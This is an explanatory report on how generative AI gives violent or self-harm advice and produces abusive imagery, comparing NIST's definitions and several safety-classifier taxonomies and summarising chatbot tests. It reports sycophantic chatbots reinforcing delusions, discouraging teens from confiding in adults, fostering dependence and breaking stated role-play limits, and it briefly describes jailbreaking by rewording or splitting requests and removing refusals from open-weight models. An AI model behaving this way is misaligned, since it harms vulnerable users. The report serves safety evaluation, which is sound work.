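# Violent or dangerous advice and obscene or abusive content from generative AI

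## What the two harm categories cover

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video in response to a request. It can cause harm by giving violent or dangerous advice or by producing obscene or abusive content. A chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, when a person in distress mentions thoughts of suicide and it encourages them instead of pointing the person toward help. An app produces abusive content when a teenager uploads an ordinary photograph of a classmate and it returns a realistic fake nude.

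The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, defined both harms in July 2024 in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The framework is general guidance on managing the risks of AI, and a profile applies it to a particular technology or setting. This profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Dangerous advice falls under the third and abusive imagery under the eleventh. Information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is listed separately, as the first risk. Advice on building such a weapon would also be advice to break the law, so NIST evidently separated CBRN by subject and not by the kind of answer a chatbot gives.

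### The systems and their safeguards

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction, adding each result to the text so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns broad patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine it for use, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalizing the rest.

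An image generator learns from pictures and composes new ones to fit written requests. During training, its network learns its own visual features. Early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper ones to faces and objects. Neither text generators nor image generators look up stored answers, so removing harmful examples from the training data does not guarantee harmless output. NIST warns that capable models can produce sexual abuse imagery even after training on "clean" data.

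Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse all or part of a request. Many companies then add safety classifiers, separate models that label prompts or outputs by type of harm so that the service can block them or send them to a human reviewer. These classifiers are part of the finished product rather than the model inside it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this distinction by describing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

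A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce output that its safeguards should stop. In red-teaming, testers also try to draw harmful output from a system, but they do it to help the developer find weak points. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that jailbreaking has become more difficult, but that users still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

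Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall such a model after release, users can remove its refusals more easily, and no company monitors how they use it. A copy on a home computer may also lack a classifier that works well on a company's servers.

Abusive imagery includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CSAM can be recorded by a camera, altered from an existing picture, or generated entirely by a model. NCII is sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Both existed long before generative AI, which made them much easier to produce. Nudification, the use of AI to turn an ordinary picture of a person into a nude or sexual one, needs no skill in photo editing. According to NIST,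 the websites and apps that generate synthetic NCII had moved from niche forums to mainstream, automated businesses by mid-2024.

### NIST's definitions in draft and final form

NIST released the first draft of its profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), on April 29, 2024. It took comments until June 2 and replaced the draft with the final version, under the same title, on July 26. One harm category changed a good deal between the two versions, and the other hardly changed.

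| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the advice category** | Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Content | Violent, inciting, radicalizing or threatening content | Unchanged |
| Advice | Recommendations to self-harm or to conduct "criminal or otherwise illegal activities" | Recommendations to self-harm or to conduct "illegal activities" |
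| Hateful content | Absent; a separate category, Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization, covers it | Added: difficulty controlling public exposure to hateful, disparaging or stereotyping content |
| **Name of the imagery category** | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Unchanged |
| Scope | Obscene, degrading or abusive imagery, with synthetic CSAM and NCII of adults as the named examples | Unchanged, except that the imagery is now imagery "which can cause harm" |

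NIST split up the draft's toxicity category, moving hate speech in with violence and keeping uneven performance across groups and languages under a new name, Harmful Bias or Homogenization. The final text pairs hate speech with violence because hateful speech may fuel dangerous or violent behavior later. That link is plausible, but the resulting category is loose. It covers both a chatbot that tells one user how to hurt themselves and a chatbot that produces slurs for thousands of readers, which differ in victim, setting and what a tester would have to measure. The older name, dangerous or violent recommendations, describes the advice better, although the draft's definition also covered violent and threatening content that recommends nothing.

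Both definitions use the word "eased," counting a harm as a risk of generative AI because the technology makes certain content easier to produce or get. This fits abusive imagery well, since making a fake nude once took skill and time and now takes a photograph and an app. It fits self-harm less well, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is introducing a recommendation into a conversation that might have gone another way, rather than giving the user easier access to something they were looking for.

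NIST also rewrote its account of people in distress. The draft said that chatbots at the time were "unequipped or unable to respond appropriately" when users revealed mental health problems, or to direct them to help. The final text focuses on the users instead, saying that they may disclose such problems and that studies have found they react badly to unhelpful responses. This claim is more cautious and drops the draft's explicit standard for what a chatbot should do.

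The discussion of abusive imagery changed more than the definition did. NIST's draft cited AI-generated intimate images of a prominent entertainer, which spread across social media and drew hundreds of millions of views. It also cautioned that not all explicit content is legally obscene, abusive or non-consensual. The final version replaces both passages with a description of the harm from non-consensual intimate imagery, which disproportionately affects women and sexual minorities and can lead to worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts. The deleted caution still matters for anyone who applies the category, because a filter that blocks all nudity will also block images that are not abusive.

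### Malfunction or misuse

In the draft, NIST asked commenters whether it should sort the twelve risks into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks. The final text keeps a flat list and gives the grouping in a footnote as "one possible way" to sort the risks, crediting part of the idea to an international scientific report on AI safety published by the UK. The footnote still uses the name Dangerous or Violent Recommendations, most likely left over from the draft. It lists that risk under technical or model risks, along with confabulation, the confident production of false statements. It lists obscene content and CBRN information under misuse by humans.

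The grouping reflects a difference in who wants the output. Someone told by a chatbot that suicide is a reasonable choice may have come for comfort. In that case the user is the victim, and nobody has attacked the system. NIST observes that restrictions on certain prompts can fail when a user phrases things less explicitly or in an unfamiliar way, and it uses "jailbreaking" only for crafting such prompts on purpose. A user in distress can get past the same restrictions by accident. Refusing is not enough, given how such users react to unhelpful responses, so the developer has to work out what a good answer would be.

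Someone who requests a fake nude usually wants what the system produces. The victim is another person, who may never have used an AI product and may learn of the image only after others have seen it. A refusal is a sufficient safeguard if it holds, but the requester has a motive to try again, look for a jailbreak, or switch to an open-weight model that refuses nothing. The harm can also extend beyond the person depicted. NIST notes that even when synthetic CSAM resembles no actual child, its prevalence can divert time and resources from the search for real victims.

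The footnote sorts single incidents better than whole categories. A man who asks a chatbot to help plan an assault is misusing it, but the reply would still be a dangerous recommendation, which the footnote lists only as a model risk. NIST could have listed such recommendations in two groups, just as it listed data privacy in all three, and it acknowledged that some risks span more than one group. Abusive imagery also has a technical side, as investigators found known CSAM in several common training datasets, where it had ended up without any user asking for it.

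The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to the report behind the footnote, uses much the same scheme, with the headings malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts misleading advice under malfunctions and the criminal use of AI-generated content under malicious use. Companion chatbots come under systemic risks, and a small share of their users show growing loneliness. If a long relationship with a companion chatbot ended in self-harm, the case could therefore belong under malfunctions or systemic risks, depending on whether an investigator blamed a particular reply or the months of reliance before it.

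### Sexual text

NIST's heading uses the word "content" for obscene, degrading or abusive material, but the definition beneath it refers to "imagery." That leaves out text from a language model, such as a sexual story about a child, a sexual conversation with a minor, or degrading sexual messages about a named colleague. Some sexual text fits elsewhere in the profile. For example, a threat of rape is threatening content, and a sexual slur against a group is hateful or disparaging content. Another NIST category, Human-AI Configuration, mentions emotional entanglement between people and AI systems. This may touch on sexual role-play with a companion chatbot, although the category concerns the attachment rather than the words. A sexual story about a child that contains no threats or recommendations has no clear place in the profile.

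Sound is a borderline case. The definition of abusive content does not name fake sexual voice recordings, but NIST's discussion of it mentions "deepfakes" of real people. Elsewhere in the profile, that term covers synthetic audiovisual material as well as photorealistic pictures, and if it has the same meaning here, such recordings would probably count. An organization that bases its tests directly on the two definitions could test its image generator thoroughly and never check what its chatbot writes about sex.

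### The standing of the profile

NIST wrote the profile, which is voluntary, under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reports that the profile suggests more than 200 actions across the twelve risks. It also quotes Jessica Newman, a specialist in AI security policy, who found the final version clearer and more comprehensive in many places but regretted that NIST had ignored calls for a category on work and the labor market.

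The agency promised to revise the profile as evidence accumulated but had not done so by mid-2026, when the project's official web page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the July 2024 text as the latest version. The parent framework, however, is under revision. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a new title, but its September 30, 2026 version still links to the framework under the old name.

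The instruction applies to the parent framework and does not mention self-harm, violence or sexual imagery. If NIST makes the same edits to the generative AI profile, the passage most likely to change is the one on hateful and stereotyping content, which the agency added to the advice category in July 2024.

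## How different lists of harms draw the lines

NIST's category of dangerous, violent or hateful content is too broad to test as it stands. Two people could disagree about whether the same reply fits, and a single score would not show whether a chatbot had failed on suicide, assault or slurs. Organizations that test or filter AI systems therefore divide broad categories into narrower ones and write a rule for each that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. People apply the rules to sample replies, and developers can use those judgments to train a classifier to label the rest.

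No list has become standard. Each organization wrote its own for its own purpose, and the same reply can be acceptable under one list but not another.

### Five lists in use

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which sends a chatbot a set of prompts and counts the replies that break its rules. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sorts the benchmark's twelve hazards into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. Sexual content and specialized advice are "contextual" hazards, which a tester can leave out where they do no harm, as with sexual content on an erotic fiction service. A hazard is a potential source of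 harm, and a reply can break the rules without hurting anyone.

Meta's Llama Guard safety classifiers use categories from an earlier MLCommons list. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) set out thirteen hazards. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the classifier's fourteen categories as those thirteen plus abuse of code interpreters, the tools that run code for a model. Llama Guard 4 has the same fourteen. AILuminate now treats elections as part of specialized advice, so its list no longer exactly matches Llama Guard's.

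OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen labels for text, some of which also apply to images. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure AI Content Safety, has only four harm categories but grades each at four levels of severity.

The most recent list comes from Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark for comparing safety classifiers. They found existing lists unsuitable because some had more than 50 categories, others left out harms, and some split cyberattacks into several categories but grouped assault, drug offenses and harassment into one. Their list has eleven categories. Three (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation) match risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the rest come from a review of earlier lists.

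| | AILuminate | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI | Azure | BELLS-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violent crime** | Violent Crimes | Violent Crimes | illicit/violent for instructions, violence for depictions | Violence | Physical Harm |
| **Self-harm** | Suicide and Self-Harm | Suicide & Self-Harm | self-harm, with separate labels for intent and instructions | Self-Harm | Self-Harm |
| **Sexual content** | Sexual Content (optional) | Sexual Content | sexual | Sexual | Sexual Content |
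| **Child exploitation** | Child Sexual Exploitation | Child Sexual Exploitation | sexual/minors | Sexual, at the highest level | Harm to Minors |
| **Hate** | Hate | Hate | hate, hate/threatening | Hate and Fairness | Hate Speech |
| **Weapons** | Indiscriminate Weapons; illegal firearms under Nonviolent Crimes | Indiscriminate Weapons; unlicensed firearms under Non-Violent Crimes | No separate label; illicit/violent covers getting a weapon | Violence | CBRN; other weapons under Physical Harm |

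### Depicting, encouraging or instructing

Under AILuminate, a reply may describe a violent crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" one. It can recount the history of a famous murder, for example, but praising the murderer is a violation. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter. A reply may contain information about the subject, but it may not describe the abuse itself.

Ghosh and colleagues add two rules that settle many borderline cases. The first allows characters in a story to say things the chatbot should not say in its own voice. For example, one bank robber can urge another to go ahead. The second allows common knowledge, meaning general information too indirect to act on, unless the user shows malicious intent. A reply can exceed common knowledge by revealing something obscure or by assembling public facts into a plan. The latter matters for chatbots because they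 are especially good at combining scattered information.

Other lists treat fiction differently. KORA, a child-safety benchmark, counts depictions of sexual violence "regardless of fictional framing." OpenAI labels depictions separately from advice. Its "violence" label applies to any content showing death or injury, while "illicit" and "illicit/violent" apply to advice on committing illegal acts. In the company's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone is encouraging harm. A refusal that discusses the harmful subject can also trigger a flag, and OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy instead of blocking content automatically.

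### Illegal or harmful

Several AILuminate categories depend on what the law prohibits. The violent crimes category covers "unlawful" violence, but the benchmark applies the same rules everywhere and does not specify which jurisdiction's law applies. This causes no difficulty with murder, but it does with prostitution, which is legal in some countries. Llama Guard lists prostitution as a sex-related crime, while AILuminate does not.

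Azure avoids the problem because its Violence category covers language about any physical action intended to hurt, damage or kill, whether or not the action is lawful. But the category is so broad that it includes both a soldier's memoir and a plan for an assault, which only the severity level can distinguish.

For self-harm, AILuminate uses a different test, based on the purpose of the act. A reply that encourages suicide, cutting or disordered eating is unacceptable under this category, but one that encourages smoking or extreme sports is acceptable because injury is not the desired result.

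AILuminate and Llama Guard take the legal approach and put threats under nonviolent crimes, because a threat may be a crime without being a violent one. OpenAI has a label for threatening harassment, and Azure puts threats under Violence. NIST's definition groups threatening content with violent content, so an organization that checked itself against NIST using only AILuminate's violent crimes score would miss threats.

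### Verdicts, confidence and severity

Llama Guard labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is unsafe, lists the codes of the categories involved. AILuminate also has two outcomes, violating and nonviolating. OpenAI's classifier adds a score between 0 and 1 for each label. The score measures the classifier's confidence that the label applies, not the severity of the content, so a clear description of a slap could score higher than a vague reference to a killing.

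Azure rates content by severity as safe, low, medium or high. A violent scene in a novel is low if it does not glorify violence, instructions for hurting someone are medium, and planning an attack is high. Developers can choose a threshold to suit their product, such as flagging low-severity violence in an app for children but not in one for crime writers.

A severity scale has to rank different kinds of content together. Microsoft rates historical references to genocide, without endorsement, as medium, the same level as instructions for violence against an individual. A threshold therefore cannot block the instructions, which could help someone commit a crime, and allow the historical references, which may be upsetting to read. The company's page also calls the low threshold the "least restrictive setting," although it explains that this setting flags everything from low severity upward.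 A developer who chose it based on that description would get the most flagging instead of the least.

In *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle text and pictures, three AI judges give each output both a yes-or-no verdict and a rating from 0 to 3. A 0 is a refusal, 1 a harmless answer, 2 a moderate risk and 3 a high risk.

### Text and images

Rules written for text do not transfer easily to images. Microsoft wrote separate image definitions for Azure, under which a gun on display is low-severity violence and healed self-harm scars are low-severity self-harm. Lee and colleagues made separate lists, with seven categories for image outputs and nine for text.

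OpenAI's service checks images for violence, self-harm and adult sexual content, but its labels for hate, harassment, illegal advice and sexual content involving minors work only on text. An image sent without text gets a score of zero for those labels, which a developer could mistake for a clean result. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to this service and offers approved organizations a separate image classifier for that material.

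Llama Guard 4 also accepts images, but according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it is meant to classify them only alongside text and does not support images made by generative AI. It is therefore unsuitable for checking an image generator's output.

AILuminate's safety benchmark covers only text. Its category for child sexual exploitation and OpenAI's label for minors both include written descriptions of abuse. They therefore cover sexual stories about children, which NIST's definition of abusive imagery leaves out, but do not cover the pictures NIST meant to include.

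### The reply or the person

Most of these rules concern what a chatbot produces. A system could also consider what the user intends or whether the user is in danger. Egal and Taskin's November 2026 audit, *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, measured how often published lists cover either.

They collected 174 categories from 17 sources: nine deployed safety systems, including the four commercial and industry lists above, and eight research or child-safety frameworks. They then checked whether each category's definition describes the model's output, the user's intent or the user's own situation. Thirty categories had no definition specific enough to classify. Of the remaining 144, 104 describe output, 25 describe intent and 15 describe the user's state or the effect on the user.

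The paper also classifies those 15 categories by the source of the harm. In ten, the source is the AI system, for instance when it makes a child emotionally dependent. Two concern the user giving away personal information, two do not specify a source, and one, OpenAI's label for self-harm intent, concerns harm that users may do to themselves. None covers harm that another person is doing to the user. Child abuse appears on many of the lists, but always as something the model must not produce or a user must not seek. Even KORA's category for domestic harm and neglect governs how a chatbot talks about homes where these occur.

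The gap matters because children often reveal abuse indirectly, in the middle of a conversation about something else. In August 2026 Egal and Taskin wrote five short conversations based on research into how children do this and tried them on six public chatbots. In one, a child getting help with science homework mentions having been outside until one in the morning because their mother's boyfriend "was in a mood again." Five chatbots offered brief sympathy and confirmed that the homework was long enough, and the sixth, Grok, went straight to the homework. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. Seven identified a safety problem and pointed to a source of help, and six of those were replies to the one conversation in which the child described a friend's abuse outright and asked how to keep it secret.

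The counts are better supported than the explanation. The two authors did all the coding, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they classed a self-harm category from NVIDIA, the chipmaker, as output, although its definition includes expressions of self-harm intent. They also relied on Azure's short category definitions. Microsoft's detailed severity levels do mention "personal experiences of violence," but rate them as mildly harmful content. A child's account of a beating could therefore be labeled, and the filter would block it at the strictest setting.

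Egal and Taskin's chatbot trial was small, English-only, and run once, and they call it a demonstration rather than a measurement. It cannot show that the missing category caused the weak replies, because they had no chatbot with such a category for comparison. A chatbot could learn to respond well without the category, but nobody using the current lists would be measuring whether it did.

Adding the category would not be simple either. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary remarks. Existing classifiers lead to blocking or refusal, which is the wrong response to a child asking for help, and alerting a parent could alert the abuser. The paper proposes no detector, only that benchmarks name and report the problem.

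### One request under five lists

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a man could hurt his former partner. In the first version, the user is a novelist, and the chatbot writes a violent scene without a usable method. In the second, the user wants to hurt his own former partner, gives her real name, and receives practical advice. The labels below follow from the published definitions, but a classifier might assign different ones in practice.

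| | Novelist, violent scene | Real person, practical advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AILuminate** | No violation | Violent Crimes |
| **Llama Guard 4** | Probably safe, but no written rule on fiction | Violent Crimes |
| **OpenAI** | violence | illicit/violent |
| **Azure** | Violence, low | Violence, medium; high if the text plans an attack |
| **BELLS-O** | No written rule on fiction | Physical Harm |

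All five lists have a label for the second version, but they differ on the novelist's request. AILuminate's exception for stories allows the scene, while OpenAI's label applies to it because it depicts violence. BELLS-O probably would not include the request, since Waibl and colleagues restricted their content tests to clearly harmful or clearly harmless examples.

If the novelist asks for realism and the chatbot supplies a method that would work, the lists agree more closely. AILuminate's exception lets a character encourage a crime, but a chatbot must not enable one with uncommon knowledge, even when the user means no harm. The reply therefore violates AILuminate's rule on violent crimes. OpenAI's "illicit/violent" label also applies, and Azure's rating rises from low to medium.

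None of the five lists requires a named victim for its violence label. Under AILuminate, the wish to hurt a real woman is evidence of malicious intent, which removes the allowance for common knowledge, so general information that was acceptable for the novelist may no longer be acceptable. Azure's rating depends on whether the text contains a plan for an attack or a reference to stalking, whether or not it names anyone.

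The lists differ again if the chatbot refuses the second request. AILuminate records no violation, since it scores the reply and uses the prompt only as context. Llama Guard can check the two separately, marking the man's message unsafe and the refusal safe. OpenAI's service also scores both, but it has a label only for intent to hurt oneself, not for intent to hurt someone else. If the man said what he was going to do without using threatening language or asking for advice, his message might not fit any of the service's labels well.

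He might also ask where she lives. A reply containing her private address would break the privacy rules of AILuminate, Llama Guard and BELLS-O. OpenAI's thirteen labels and Azure's four harm categories do not include privacy, although Azure's Violence category covers stalking.

### What goes wrong when lists differ

Classifier scores based on different lists of harms are hard to compare. The description of Llama Guard 4 published by NVIDIA omits comparisons with competing classifiers because those typically follow other safety policies. Two companies that use Llama Guard may also enforce different rules, because Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions. Meta's longer sample wording forbids depictions of nude adults, while the standard definition mentions only erotica.

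The number of categories in a benchmark can change a chatbot's overall failure rate even when its behavior stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives bad replies to 10% of self-harm prompts and to no others. If the benchmark weights its categories equally, the overall failure rate is about 0.8% with twelve categories and 2.5% with four. The imbalance that Waibl and colleagues criticized also affects the average, because a list with several entries for cyberattacks and one for assault gives cyberattacks more weight.

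Comparisons between text and images have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced harmful output for 26.4% of their text-to-image prompts and 6.2% of their text-to-text prompts. Most of the other models they tested on both tasks showed a gap in the same direction. They concluded that safety training works less well for images, which is plausible, but some of the gap may come from the tests themselves, because the two tests used different scenarios and lists of harms.

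Some harms, including the fake nude of a classmate, also do not fit neatly under one label. AILuminate counts the non-consensual sharing of intimate images as a sex-related crime but tests only text. Llama Guard's version of that category does not mention such images, though they might count as visual sexual harassment. OpenAI's "sexual" label can flag the picture but does not distinguish a fake nude from consensual pornography, and the label for minors does not work on images. Azure's image definitions cover child sexual exploitation, but for an adult victim they mention voyeurism but not faked or altered pictures. BELLS-O names non-consensual intimate material but puts it in the same category as ordinary pornography, so a reviewer who saw only the label "Sexual Content" would not know that there was a victim.

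## How chatbots come to give violent or self-harm advice

Chatbot replies that encourage suicide or help plan an attack mostly come from the same training that makes a chatbot useful. None of the companies behind these lists wants such replies.

### From training text to a harmful answer

During pre-training, a language model learns from text such as medical references, news reports, crime novels and forum posts. This text contains facts about drugs, weapons and injuries, as well as many ways of talking about them, from a doctor's caution to a forum user's hopelessness. Developers can filter out some of the worst material, but many dangerous facts have ordinary uses. For example, a parent deciding which medicines to lock away needs much of the same information as someone who intends to misuse them.

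Post-training then makes the model inclined to answer, because people tend to prefer replies that answer the question fully. This works well for nearly every request, but the model has to learn separately to refuse the exceptions.

To train a model to handle dangerous requests, developers collect examples of them, write or select the replies they want, and reward the model for giving similar ones. The desired reply may be a refusal or a safe completion, which helps as far as the policy allows and leaves out the harmful part. Training changes the probabilities from which the model chooses words, so a refusal becomes more likely when a request resembles the examples. It does not give the model a rule to check each request against. A dangerous request with unusual phrasing may look more like an everyday question, and the model then answers it like one.

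More examples help, but they cannot cover every wording. Developers could also make the model refuse anything that looks remotely dangerous, but it would then turn away nurses, novelists and worried parents, a fault called over-refusal. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* quotes OpenAI's model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, as describing "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm."

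Some users exploit these gaps with jailbreaks, but the failures below can also happen to people who are not trying to trick the chatbot.

### Intent spread over several questions

Someone might express hatred of a group in one message, then ask about a building and a gun in the next two. Many people ask about buildings and guns for ordinary reasons. These questions are alarming only because of the first message, so the chatbot has to interpret each one in light of the whole conversation.

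In late 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested chatbots by posing as users planning attacks. In one conversation, the user expressed contempt for women and interest in a misogynist killer before asking where to buy a gun near a particular school. Meta's chatbot suggested some options and described two shooting ranges. In another conversation, Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice on rifles, according to CCDH's key findings, which are reprinted in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. Copilot's warning suggests that the model detected the danger but that this did not change the rest of its answer.

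### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. Post-training can produce it as a side effect because people often give higher ratings to replies that support what they already think, and training on those ratings makes agreement more likely. Sycophancy is a nuisance for someone who wants an honest opinion of a business plan, but it is dangerous for someone who believes that strangers are sending them secret messages or that their family would be better off without them.

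UK psychologists who tested ChatGPT-5 in 2025 found that it reinforced delusional beliefs and failed to flag risky behavior. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that tracks AI incidents, recorded the study in *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025).

Agreement can also take milder forms. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, used accounts registered to teenagers. One tester told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much. It accepted the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult when another person posed a risk to the teenager, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

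Eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 portray sycophancy as a design choice. Kris Mayes, Arizona's attorney general, alleged that the company had embedded "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails" (Cassie S, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States*). Flattery in a transcript doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted it or failed to correct it, because training on ratings can produce the same behavior without anyone planning it. Internal company documents would be better evidence of intent.

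### Long conversations

Safeguards that work in the first few messages may weaken later in a conversation. In 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab sent thousands of queries from teen test accounts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. But in longer conversations "performance degraded dramatically," according to a passage quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. Common Sense Media asked the companies to fix this problem and either address the limits of their mental health support or disable it for teenagers.

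A likely cause is that a model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation. After a hundred warm, agreeable messages, another is the most natural continuation, and the developer's instructions have become a small part of the text. If the safety examples were mostly short exchanges, the model has also had little training on long ones. The danger may also build up gradually, with no single message that marks the change. In a statement quoted in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, OpenAI similarly said that some conversations begin harmlessly and shift into sensitive territory.

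Other parts of the app can also fail. In one of the institute's simulated conversations, the tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, and the app interrupted to ask which of two versions of ChatGPT's reply the tester preferred.

### Role-play and memory

In role-play, the model writes what a character would say, and a character may threaten, despair or approve of violence. The model sometimes breaks a limit it has just stated. When a tester with a teen account asked for a scene in which a woman threatened to harm herself, ChatGPT wrote that it would not play the scene, then began it in the next sentence. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid first-person violent role-play even if it is not graphic.

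A chatbot's memory feature carries information from one chat to another. Without it, a new chat may contain no trace of what the user disclosed the day before, but users may be able to erase warning signs from memory. One tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. The chatbot said it had removed the disclosures from memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute argued that a chatbot should treat such a request as a safety matter instead of a routine edit.

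### Instructions, encouragement and failure to respond

These routes can lead a chatbot to give instructions for harming someone, encourage a person to do it, or fail to respond to signs that the person is in danger.

A chatbot can do harm by encouraging a user, even if it gives them no new information. A person with suicidal thoughts may already know how to act on them and be held back by fear, doubt or attachment to other people. A reply that praises their resolve may weaken one of those restraints. A chatbot is also available at any hour and may seem to be the only one who understands, which can make the user less likely to confide in someone who could intervene. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities.

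The same applies to violence against others. A chatbot's approval might make an attack seem justified to someone with a grievance and a weapon, even though they do not need its advice.

The distinction affects which safeguards work. A filter can look for instructions by subject, but encouragement may use only kind, ordinary words. A failure to respond may also contain nothing objectionable. In Egal and Taskin's trial, for example, some replies offered brief sympathy and went back to the homework.

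### Tests with simulated teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), CCDH researchers posed as three 13-year-olds in the summer of 2025: one who was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, one fixated on losing weight, and one interested in alcohol and drugs. They used 20 prompts for each persona in conversations with ChatGPT, then ran each set 20 more times through the API, a connection meant for software developers. The API runs produced 1,200 replies, and the researchers counted 53% of them as harmful, according to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*. Education Week (2025) reported that 47% of the 638 harmful replies led to a follow-up message that encouraged further harmful behavior.

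Because the 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts, the percentage measures how ChatGPT handled those prompts, not how often it harms teenagers. The API may also lack some of the app's protections. PBS reported that ChatGPT often gave helpful information, such as a crisis hotline, but that the researchers easily got past its refusals. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact professionals or people they trust.

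CCDH then compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o gave 52, according to Futurism. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 was also more likely to continue risky conversations. The gap in harmful replies is small enough to be partly chance, but the result gives no sign that GPT-5 was safer.

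OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect an early October 2025 update to GPT-5, which it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, by the company's own measure, replies that fell short of its desired behavior declined by 65–80%. The two findings are compatible because CCDH's results concern the earlier version.

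The Youth AI Safety Institute ran a larger test in 2026, using more than 4,000 prompts. It ran about half before and half after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of added protections for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI announced on August 18. The test included 390 different prompts on mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor, and testers checked what each reply to those 201 contained.

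| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The averages don't show how widely the results varied by subject. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% on depression, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for them. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, often a check on the teenager's safety, but only 13% did afterward.

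ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in this test. Its main fault was failing to connect teenagers with help. CCDH's earlier tests, in 2025, had produced many dangerous instructions. ChatGPT may have improved, but the groups used different prompts and scoring.

The institute also tested alerts that OpenAI can send to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these conversations, which lasted up to an hour, led to an alert. Four alerts arrived during weeks of other testing. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject.

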